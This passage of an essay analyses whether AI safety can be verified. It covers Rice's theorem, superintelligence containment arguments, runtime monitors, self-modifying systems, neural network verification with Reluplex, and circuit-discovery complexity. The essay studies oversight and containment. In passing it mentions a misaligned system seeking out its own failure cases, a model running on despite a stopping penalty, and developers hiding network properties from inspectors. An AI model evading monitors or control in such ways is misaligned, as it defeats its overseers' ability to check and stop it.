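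These proofs establish a computability limit that doesn't depend on who or what does the checking, so it applies to a superhuman interpreter as much as to a human.

### What a checker can know about one program

The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* argues that one AI can't reliably discover how another makes decisions by studying its source code, even if the two are identical. A reply points out that Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that works for all programs. For example, the halting problem is undecidable, but a program containing only the instruction "return 0" obviously halts.

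The post mistakenly swaps the order of "every" and "some". For every checker, there is some program it can't classify correctly. It doesn't follow that there is some program that no checker can classify correctly, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

Some individual programs are still very hard to check. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether any odd number is perfect. A programmer could write a short program that checks each odd number in turn and does something harmful if it finds a perfect one. Nobody currently knows whether that program is safe. A better mathematician, human or artificial, might find out, and Rice's theorem is no reason to doubt that.

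We can even describe a safe program that a particular checker can't certify. Suppose the checker certifies a program only after proving it safe from a fixed list of axioms. A programmer writes a program that works through everything provable from those axioms and does harm only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the checker can't certify the program. Another checker can certify it by using an extra axiom, but a similar program exists for that checker.

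In the unreviewed preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) reaches the related conclusion that any fixed verifier that never wrongly certifies a system will miss some systems that comply with a policy. Hasan also writes that compliant systems can't be certified once their complexity passes a threshold. This is too strong if it means all of them. For example, a program that always returns 0 has very high Kolmogorov complexity if its code also contains a million random digits, but a verifier can ignore the digits after checking that the program never uses them.

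A checker that may answer "unknown" can avoid all errors simply by giving that answer every time, so its usefulness depends on how often it gives a verdict on the programs people care about. Rice's theorem doesn't establish how often that is. The programs a checker can't decide might be rare or might include every powerful AI, and only studying actual systems can show which.

Programmers can also write programs that are easy to check. Another reply to the forum post mentions Coq, a programming language whose checker accepts only programs that are certain to halt. It also rejects some programs that would have halted, which programmers then have to rewrite or do without. Neural networks fit this approach less easily because training selects weights that give good results, whether or not a checker can verify them.

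### Finding a violation and ruling one out

A general method can detect whether a program ever does something forbidden if it does, at least when someone can recognise the forbidden act. The checker runs the program for one step on the first possible input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. Any violation happens on some input after some number of steps, so the checker eventually finds it. If there is no violation, the search never ends and never shows that the program is safe.

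Even a cleverer method that checks certificates of safety would fail to certify some safe programs, provided it never certifies an unsafe one. Suppose instead that every safe program had a certificate that a fixed procedure could check, and no unsafe program had one. A checker could then search for a violation while also searching through all possible certificates in order of length. Every program is either safe or unsafe, so one of the searches would always succeed, and the checker would correctly classify every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

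A tester can prove that a program is unsafe by provoking a dangerous output, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is safe. A faster AI tester would find dangerous outputs sooner, but even after a long search that found none, further testing could still reveal one.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), another unreviewed preprint, connects this asymmetry to the Rice–Shapiro theorem. Roughly, a general procedure can confirm a property only if a finite part of a program's behaviour establishes it. Such a procedure can therefore confirm that a program produces a forbidden output, but not that it never does, because that depends on all of the program's behaviour. The preprint extends the result from outputs to other observable behaviour, such as the operations a program performs along the way.

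Some properties can be neither confirmed nor refuted in this way. An example is "answers every question it receives". No finite number of answers confirms it, and a question unanswered for a year might still get an answer tomorrow.

The asymmetry gives an advantage to monitors, which watch a program while it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, who found that examining a program before it runs can enforce only decidable policies. Monitors can also enforce some undecidable policies, but only those whose violations a search would find. For example, a monitor can block a program's attempt to delete a file without having to predict whether the program will ever try, provided it recognises the attempt before the file is gone.

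### When does the theorem apply to neural networks?

The proof of Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory and time. A single forward pass of a neural network uses a fixed amount of both. For example, a language model that has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads exactly 1,000 of them at a time has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. If it stores its numbers with fixed precision, each pass is a finite calculation with a definite result. Every yes-or-no question about its output is therefore decidable, because a checker could in principle run the model on every input, although there are far too many inputs to do so in practice.

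Long texts don't change this if the model's context stays fixed. Suppose the model drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. The tokens it might write next depend only on the 1,000 tokens in its context, so there are at most 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts. A checker could list which contexts can follow which, then search for a path from the starting text to a forbidden phrase. The list would be absurdly long but finite, so the search would end.

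The answer changes if the model can write notes to an unlimited external memory and a loop keeps calling it. *The hard problem of hard alignment*, a blog post, adapts the halting argument to such a system. A language model simulates an arbitrary program T, writes a harmless sentence after each step, and advocates violence if T ever stops. A checker that could always tell whether a language model would ever advocate violence would solve the halting problem.

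Undecidability applies to an idealised machine whose memory can always grow, whereas every real computer has finite memory. Melo and colleagues give the example of a one-megabit memory, which has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. That number has more than 300,000 digits, but it is finite, so only resources limit the verification of an actual machine with known inputs. Computer scientists use the idealisation because such a large bound doesn't help anyone check a program.

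### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the most gifted people. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. This requires deciding whether a program will do harm, which is undecidable for arbitrary programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that the state of the world could supply any input. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, and that mathematics limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk.

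*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that particular programs can be verified even though no general method works for every program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem without a general method for proving mathematical statements. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have formally verified an entire operating system.

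The assumption that the AI might run any program was meant to answer this objection, because checking such a machine seems to require checking all programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, so this ability doesn't make them unpredictable in principle.

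CSER is right that being able to run any program is different from running every program. An office computer could run a virus, but it won't if it only ever runs a calculator. Restricting what an AI runs may still make it less useful. Melo and colleagues note that the most autonomous AI agents write and run their own code, which is part of what makes them useful. Developers who want guarantees might have to limit such agents to code that a checker can verify.

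CSER goes a little too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A program that searches for an odd perfect number takes only a few lines of code, and nobody designed Rule 110 to be a universal computer. The reply also concedes that complex AI systems may be hard to predict in practice and may have unintended consequences.

A separate problem is that containing a program doesn't always require predicting what it will do. The program in the proof runs T and then calls an explicit operation that harms people. A monitor could contain this program perfectly by letting it run and blocking that operation, without determining whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their control strategy has to judge the whole program before it runs. Real harmful actions are harder to block because they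 aren't labelled as harmful. A bank transfer, for example, might pay for groceries or for a weapon. But recognising harm is a different problem from the halting problem, and the theorem doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

A proof can cover unlimited inputs. For example, we can prove that a program that doubles whole numbers never outputs an odd number, without knowing anything about where its inputs come from. This counters Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, and so can't help with a machine that takes the state of the world as its input. A checker may also answer "unknown" instead of guessing, so it doesn't follow that, as they claim, a checker will at best have a small but positive error rate.

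Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are simple computers that run on a blank tape and write as many symbols as possible before halting. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of internal states. In 2021, they reported that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 by proving that no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. So undecidability didn't prevent people from determining whether each five-state machine halts, although they would need new methods for larger machines.

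The number of states in a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. A program with a million lines that each print "I am not dangerous" has far more states than any five-state machine, but it is very easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the number of states when they argue that a superintelligence must be harder to check than a busy beaver.

### Machines that are certain to halt

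Melo and colleagues, writing in *Scientific Reports*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and conclude that developers should build systems whose alignment is provable from the start. If basic components have a desired property and the permitted ways of combining them preserve it, developers can build an unlimited variety of systems with that property.

An ordinary feed-forward network always finishes its calculation, and if its inputs are L bits long, a checker has 2ᴸ cases to consider. Melo and colleagues therefore call the network's alignment decidable, though intractable. They also propose an approach that requires much less computation. A "judge" program examines each output before anyone uses it and replaces any output it rejects with one it accepts. For example, if a network is supposed to output a probability but sometimes produces 1.3, a final step can reduce any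 number above 1 to 1. This guarantees that the output will never exceed 1, even if nobody understands the network.

This works if somebody can write the judge, which is easy for probabilities but very hard for human values. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty. The guarantee also covers only what the judge examines. If the judge checks one output at a time, it may approve each instruction in a plan that is harmful as a whole.

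Loops can also remove the guarantee of halting. A language model normally stops writing when it produces a special end marker, but it might never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. Some reasoning methods deliberately keep the model going by adding "Wait" when it would otherwise stop. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly can run forever even if each call has a maximum length. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the entire system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

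They claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is too strong if the system can receive inputs of any length. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs another program T for n steps, and outputs 13 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The program halts on every input, but it outputs 13 on some input exactly when T eventually stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every program of this kind, whether it ever outputs 13.

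A fixed limit on the number of steps does solve the problem. A program that must stop after 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input, however long the input is. That leaves finitely many cases, so a checker can go through them all. The counter that Melo and colleagues suggest sets such a limit, so their proposal works even though the general claim about halting doesn't hold.

They also suggest rewarding a system for good results and subtracting a penalty that grows with time, so that the penalty eventually outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. A reward can't guarantee halting by itself, though they say this one does. The paper is mainly about "inner alignment", the problem that a trained model may pursue something other than the objective its developers specified. A model with that problem might keep running despite the penalty. A counter outside the model's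 control would still stop it.

Melo and colleagues point out that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned. A checker that examines every case may find that the system is misaligned.

### Systems that modify themselves

In an unreviewed June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues haven't avoided undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can examine any single finite system exhaustively. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats possible hardware configurations as such structures and infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

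The theorem applies only if there is no limit on the size of configurations. If developers know the maximum memory a system will ever have, they have only finitely many configurations to consider, so the question is decidable. Even without a size limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. A particular safety claim may still have a proof that covers all sizes, just as we can prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

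The preprint's main theorem is about AI systems that rewrite their own code using an update rule, which takes a program and produces its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the update changes its safety status. The most important conditions are that the rule's effect depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Keeping the same safety status is then a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

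For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers every input and never outputs 13, and the update adds one to all its outputs. A program that always outputs 12 is safe now but unsafe after the update. To predict whether a safe program will stay safe, a checker must determine whether it ever outputs 12. No algorithm can do this for every safe program. We can see why by changing the 13 to a 12 in the program that runs T for n steps.

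A system that never stops changing what it does can still be certified as permanently safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify such a system, and that only narrow AI can therefore have a certificate of lasting safety. But under the same update rule, a program that starts by always outputting 100 will output 101 after one update, 102 after two, and so on. It changes at every update, yet it will never output 13, because its outputs start above 13 and only increase. This example meets all the theorem's conditions, though it is far too simple to show that developers could certify a self-improving AI.

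The preprint also claims that, under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can predict the next update's effect even for programs already known to be safe. One of its examples contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes every answer except the one to input 0. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right for all of them.

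Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can avoid the theorem by restricting which changes a system may make, though this may limit how much the system can improve. Developers can also make the system pause after each change until a checker approves it. Gumbau Mezquita rejects using AI supervisors, arguing that each supervisor would need another to supervise it, without end.

Another theorem in the preprint covers verifiers that check a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and approve it if they see nothing wrong. A system can behave well on those inputs and badly on others, so every such verifier can approve an unsafe system. This is a real weakness of testing, but Gumbau Mezquita extends the conclusion to all verifiers, on the grounds that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. A verifier can also read the code, however. Anyone who reads a program consisting of "return 100"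 knows what it will do on every input without testing any. An interpreter that studies a network's weights seeks this kind of knowledge, and the theorem about testing doesn't show that it will fail.

### Worst cases over inputs and over systems

Großmann (2026) uses these results more cautiously in a November position paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. Großmann cites Ayushi Agarwal's work on deciding whether a system meets a non-trivial alignment standard on all its inputs, which is computationally hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. Großmann says that such worst-case results limit the prospects for a general procedure to certify alignment in open-ended use, but don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

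This more limited conclusion does follow from the theorems. The paper, also an unreviewed preprint, makes the broader claim that alignment isn't solvable. Undecidability alone wouldn't establish that claim, and the paper also cites other evidence, including the imperfect objectives that developers use in training.

Großmann defends the use of worst cases because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult conditions as well as typical ones. That is right about the inputs to a single system, since one unsafe input makes a guarantee that the system is always safe false. But the worst case in Rice's theorem covers every program as well as every input. A developer who wants to release one model doesn't need a method that works on every possible program.

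The paper also misdescribes the result by Alfonseca and colleagues in its discussion of monitoring. According to the paper, they showed that nobody can always decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. But their proof is about predicting what a whole program will do when it runs, and it doesn't rule out a monitor that recognises a forbidden operation and blocks it.

"Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes combining a model of the world, a safety standard and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. Großmann's reply concerns a difficulty unrelated to undecidability. Any guarantee depends on the model and the standard. For example, a verifier might use a floor plan that leaves out a door to prove that a robot arm never enters the area where people stand. The proof would be correct, but someone could still walk through the door and get hurt.

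### From halting to strong emergence

In an archived manuscript, *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes use the halting problem to argue that strongly emergent phenomena are plausible. On the usual definition, nobody could deduce such phenomena from the parts of a system, even with unlimited computing power. Broad's claim about the smell of a chemical compound is an example. They adopt a weaker definition that includes anything no one could predict with any finite amount of computing power, however large.

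Murialdo and colleagues assume that the universe is a computer, or a simulation running on one, that can perform only a finite number of steps and receives only random information from outside. They then rely on a 2021 mathematical result, MIP* = RE. It implies that a questioner with modest computing power can become convinced that a program halts by cross-examining extremely powerful "provers" who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate with each other.

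Suppose a program would halt only after more steps than the universe can perform. A robot questions the provers, becomes convinced that the program halts, and raises its arm. Murialdo and colleagues argue that the robot's movement then depends partly on a fact that the universe could never have computed, which they call "ethereal information". They list six conditions that would together suffice for strong emergence and claim that five hold. The remaining condition is that somebody inside the universe can discover the answer and the evidence for it. They argue only that this is plausible, using examples such as a brain that forms by chance from random fluctuations, and don't claim to have proved that strong emergence exists.

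The argument doesn't establish a gap in the universe's calculation. The robot raises its arm because of its program, its random choices and the messages it receives. The universe can compute each of these from its previous state and any random information, without running the enormous program. If convincing messages arose by chance, they were part of the random information that the assumptions already allow. The fact that the program halts helps explain why honest provers could convince the robot, but it needn't be an additional cause. Similarly, 13 tiles can't form a rectangle with more than one row, even if nobody has computed that 13 is prime.

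The example also involves a resource limit, because a large enough computer could run the program until it halted. MIP* = RE provides a way to confirm that a program halts, but it implies that no such method can confirm that a program runs for ever. So even provers with unlimited computing power couldn't convince the questioner of every true claim that a program will never do something.

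## How much does more computing power help with questions that are decidable but hard?

Verifying a finite network is decidable, because a checker could in principle run it on every possible input. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models with a fixed context and finite precision, and for these models relies instead on a result about how much computation verification needs. A superhuman interpreter could have vastly more computing power than researchers have today, but how much that would help depends on how fast the computation needed to answer a question grows with the size of the network.

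### Verifying a network of on-off units

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied how much computation this takes for networks built from ReLU units. Their verifier receives a network and a set of conditions on its input and output, written as linear inequalities such as "the first number is at least twice the second". It has to determine whether any input that meets the input conditions leads to an output that meets the output conditions. To prove that a network never does something, one describes the forbidden output and shows that no permitted input produces it.

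A ReLU unit is on when it passes a positive number along and off when it replaces a negative one with zero. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. Standard software for linear problems can then quickly check whether a forbidden output is possible. But different inputs turn on different units, so the verifier may have to consider many on-off patterns.

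Suppose a network has one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1. One unit receives x, a second receives −x, and the output is the sum of the two units. We want to know whether the output can reach 1.5. Each unit can be on or off, so there are four patterns. If only the first unit is on, the output is x, and if only the second is on, the output is −x. Neither can exceed 1. The units can be both on or both off only when x is zero, which makes the output zero. This proves that the output never reaches 1.5 for any of the infinitely many values of x, without running the network on any of them.

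Three units would give eight patterns, and each further unit doubles the number. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Many are impossible, as in the small example, but the verifier has to determine which. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats every unit as a separate choice may end up considering every combination.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that its solutions are quick to check. A solution is an input that leads to a forbidden output, so anyone can check a proposed one by running the network on it. To show that the problem is NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translated a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false".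 Solving it means setting the variables so that at least one alternative in every clause holds.

In the translation, true is 1 and false is 0. For each clause, the network adds up the three alternatives to get s, then calculates 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 0 if no alternative holds and 1 if at least one does. The network's output is the total over all the clauses. Some extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. If the puzzle has 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and also on the Dean's problem of housing a hundred compatible students.

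### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Suppose a computer can examine about a trillion patterns in the time available. A trillion is roughly 2⁴⁰, so the computer can exhaustively check 40 units. A computer a million times faster can check 60, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. A computer 10³⁰ times faster than the original can check about 140. To reach 300 units by speed alone, the original computer would have to be about 10⁷⁸ times faster.

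Extra speed is worth far more when the cost grows as a fixed power of the problem's size n.

| Cost grows as | Gain from a computer 10⁶ times faster | Gain from a computer 10³⁰ times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n² | Problems 1,000 times larger | Problems 10¹⁵ times larger |
| n³ | Problems 100 times larger | Problems 10¹⁰ times larger |
| 1.1ⁿ | About 145 more units | About 725 more units |
| 2ⁿ | About 20 more units | About 100 more units |

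The last row describes exhaustive search, but nobody has proved that verification requires it. If P equals NP, some method can verify every ReLU network in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not rule out large improvements, such as a method whose number of steps grows as 1.1ⁿ. If each step took the same time as before, that method would let the original computer handle about 290 units, a much larger gain than exhaustive search gets from the 10³⁰-fold speed-up.

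So a superhuman interpreter's advantage on these questions would come mostly from finding better methods. In a small demonstration, Katz and colleagues gave several general-purpose solvers eight simple questions about two aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit. The most successful solver answered three. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues designed for ReLU networks, answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

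### Worst cases and aircraft networks

Reluplex avoids considering a unit's on and off cases separately where it can. It starts with a guess at the numbers inside the network, which may break some of the rules that connect them, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Meanwhile, it calculates bounds on each unit's input. If the input can only be positive under the conditions in question, the unit is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

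They tested the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out a mistake in an untested situation.

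One rule was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain positions. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the rule applied, in a total of less than eight hours. It split a unit into cases about 1,240 times per network, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. Another rule, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. On a rule about strong turns, it ran out of time on the only network Katz and colleagues tried. Reluplex also found an error in one network, which they planned to correct by retraining.

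These networks all have the same number of units, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The difficulty also depends on what is being proved. For one situation, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 would never change the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

The experiments are good evidence that the worst case can be a poor guide to networks people actually use. Translating the logic puzzles produces ReLU networks that nobody would train for a practical task such as steering an aircraft. But the aircraft networks have only five inputs, and the rules are easy to write as inequalities. Reluplex also rounds numbers during its calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors don't fully guarantee the proofs.

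Verifiers have improved since 2017. Agarwal describes exact verification in 2026 as practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers with a limited range of inputs, but considers it an open question what similar methods could guarantee for current language models. The success with aircraft networks therefore doesn't show that language models are easy to verify, though we can't assume they are as hard as the worst case.

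### Finding a circuit inside a network

An interpreter usually wants to know how a network produces its behaviour, not only whether the behaviour follows a rule. One way to find out is to look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons that is responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines several versions of this search as exact mathematical problems and determines how hard they are for multilayer perceptrons. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also matter for people who search for circuits of neurons in language models.

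The simplest version of the problem is to find a "sufficient circuit" of at most a given size for one input. This is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed. Testing a proposed circuit takes a single run. But a network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete.

Removing neurons one at a time, and restoring any whose removal changes the output, doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either alone changes the output, so the method keeps both, even though removing them together would leave it unchanged. To catch every such case, one would have to try pairs, then groups of three, and so on.

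If the circuit has to match the network on every input rather than just one, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard, because the checker has to rule out disagreement on any input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. They think the difference between the two versions helps explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the data researchers tested but not on other data.

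They obtained similar results for other searches:

- An ablation search looks for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.
- A clamping search looks for a small set that changes the output when we fix all its neurons at a given value.
- A patching search looks for a small set that makes the network respond to one input as it does to another, once we copy over that set's activity from the other input.
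- A search for a necessary circuit looks for a small set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

All of these are NP-hard, even in networks with few layers. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or get as close to that size, in percentage terms, as the user likes. Adolfi and colleagues also exclude several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. But the approximation results don't exclude a method that finds circuits up to ten times the smallest size, which might still be useful. The theorems about methods that fail in only "a small number of cases" also set a very strict limit on failures, so they don't exclude a method that fails on 1% of all networks.

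### Circuits that are easy to find

Adolfi and colleagues also found some easier problems. One is finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change it. The other neurons may be useless. Such a circuit is easy to find. If we remove the neurons one at a time in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and, we can suppose, wrong once they are all gone. At some step, then, removing one neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one, and the neurons left just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit.

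We can find a breaking point without trying every removal. We test the network with the first half of the list removed. If the output is still right, there is a breaking point in the second half, and if it is wrong, there is one in the first half. We then repeat the test within that half. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million.

Another easy problem is finding neurons that respond to a concept, meaning those that are strongly active for every input in one set and none in another. With 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of other things, the interpreter runs the network 200 times and checks which neurons qualify.

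Checking for redundancy is easy when only a few neurons need to be checked. To find out whether the output stays the same when any group of neurons from a list of 20 is removed, an interpreter can test all of the roughly one million groups, however large the rest of the network is. A list of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ groups, which is far too many to test one by one.

Adolfi and colleagues suspect that current methods succeed mainly at finding quasi-minimal circuits. Their example is a well-known automated method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which removes one component at a time if doing so has little effect on the network's behaviour. This would explain why the circuits researchers find often contain superfluous neurons and vary with the search settings.

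They allow that trained networks might have a structure that makes the hard searches easier, but they say the available evidence "speaks against" it. The evidence, mostly that existing methods often find circuits that don't match the network, is fairly weak, because a method that removes one component at a time can fail on a network that a better method would handle quickly. General-purpose solvers failed on most of the questions about aircraft networks, and Reluplex then answered them in seconds. The NP-complete searches may benefit from similar progress, since one can translate them into logic puzzles for which good solvers already exist.

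An interpreter also doesn't always need the smallest circuit. A circuit of 60 neurons may explain a behaviour well enough even if 50 would be enough to produce it. But a circuit with thousands of useless neurons explains very little. Nobody has shown how close to the smallest size a fast method can get on trained networks.

### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal uses the hardness of verification to argue that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system. A complete verifier never rejects an aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input. A tractable verifier finishes in a time bounded by a fixed power of the system's size.

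Agarwal presents two barriers, but the "semantic barrier" alone rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable. For feed-forward networks, this barrier follows from the theorem by Katz and colleagues if P and NP differ.

The "statistical barrier" is supposed to be independent of this. It is close to Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that an unsafe system can pass any finite set of tests. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

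An interpreter can tell them apart by reading the threshold. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. The statistical barrier therefore limits testers but not interpreters that have the weights. Agarwal also claims that this barrier would remain if P equalled NP. But then a fast method would exist for the questions Katz and colleagues studied, and its answers would cover infinitely many inputs, as in the small example with x and −x.

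Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of the three properties if developers give up the third. If they give up tractability, they can use exact solvers such as Reluplex, which may take exponentially long. If they give up soundness, they can test the system on a sample of inputs and accept some probability of certifying a bad system. According to Agarwal, all current alignment evaluations take this second approach, and they also measure only a proxy for alignment, such as a reward model's score.

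If developers give up completeness, they can calculate bounds. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. In the example with x and −x, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose. The sum never exceeds 1, yet the method can't rule out an output of 1.5. It never certifies anything false, but it sometimes gives no answer. Splitting the range of x at zero fixes this example, because one of the units is then off in each half. Verifiers can combine bounds with splitting and use extra computing power for more splits.

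Agarwal illustrates the trade-off with a trained network that has two inputs and 32 ReLU units. Its output should be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area, but not for one with 64% or more. Agarwal says this confirms that the three properties are incompatible, but it shows only that crude bounds can be inconclusive. An exact verifier could easily have handled the whole square. Each unit switches between on and off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so its lowest output there is at a corner, and the verifier only needs to check the corners. This check might also have revealed an output below 0.5, since training achieved only 95% accuracy on a grid of points.

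### Does tolerating errors make verification easier?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete even with a non-zero tolerance for failure, so accepting rare failures, as engineers usually can, doesn't make verification easier. A single unsafe input quickly proves that a system isn't safe, but there is no known quick way to confirm that every safe system is safe.

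Yao's proof starts with a logical formula that has m yes-or-no variables. The proof then describes a system that behaves safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. If the formula is always true, the system never fails. Otherwise, it fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ possible inputs. Yao then chooses a failure tolerance smaller than one in 2ᵐ, which doesn't allow even one failure, so the theorem only repeats the result for perfect safety.

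Yao also claims that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof covers that tolerance only for small systems. One in a billion is smaller than one in 2ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

Random testing works at that tolerance, although it takes a lot of computation. If a system fails on more than one in a billion inputs, three billion random tests will reveal a failure with a probability of about 95%. Estimates based on the weights might need less computation. Deciding exactly whether a failure rate is just above or just below the limit can still be hard, since a single input may make the difference, but engineers don't need that much precision. Extra speed also helps much more here than in exhaustive search. A computer a million times faster can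 run a million times as many tests, and so detect failures a million times rarer.

Yao gives two better reasons to worry about rare failures. First, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 12 days. Second, the inputs may not be random. A person who wants to misuse a system will look for the inputs on which it fails, and Yao argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would seek out such cases too. Random tests reveal little about how the system behaves when somebody is searching for its failures, so a proof that covers every input is then much more useful than a low average failure rate.

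### Networks that are easier to check

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues trained networks with a method that penalised both wrong answers and interval bounds that failed to rule out a wrong answer. The networks therefore tended to learn weights for which even crude bounds were conclusive.

Training can also discourage units from switching between on and off within the range of inputs that matters. If 260 of a network's 300 units never switch within that range, the verifier has at most 2⁴⁰ patterns to consider instead of 2³⁰⁰. This shortens an exhaustive search as much as making the computer 10⁷⁸ times faster would. Such training may make the network worse at its main task, and someone still has to write down the rule it should obey, as with the judge program that Melo and colleagues propose.

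Such training helps only if the developer wants the network to be verifiable. Katz and colleagues verified networks built by engineers who had no reason to make inspection difficult, but other developers might have one. Results in cryptography imply that, under widely accepted assumptions, a developer can hide some properties of a network from every efficient inspector.

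## Can a weaker checker trust a stronger AI's proof or argument?

An inspector who could never find a hidden property of a network may still be able to confirm it when given the right evidence. Many plans for having AI systems verify other AI systems rely on this difference between finding and checking. A superhuman interpreter would work out how the target system behaves, and a person or a simple program would check its evidence. If the check is good enough, nobody has to trust the interpreter.

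### Certificates and interactive proofs

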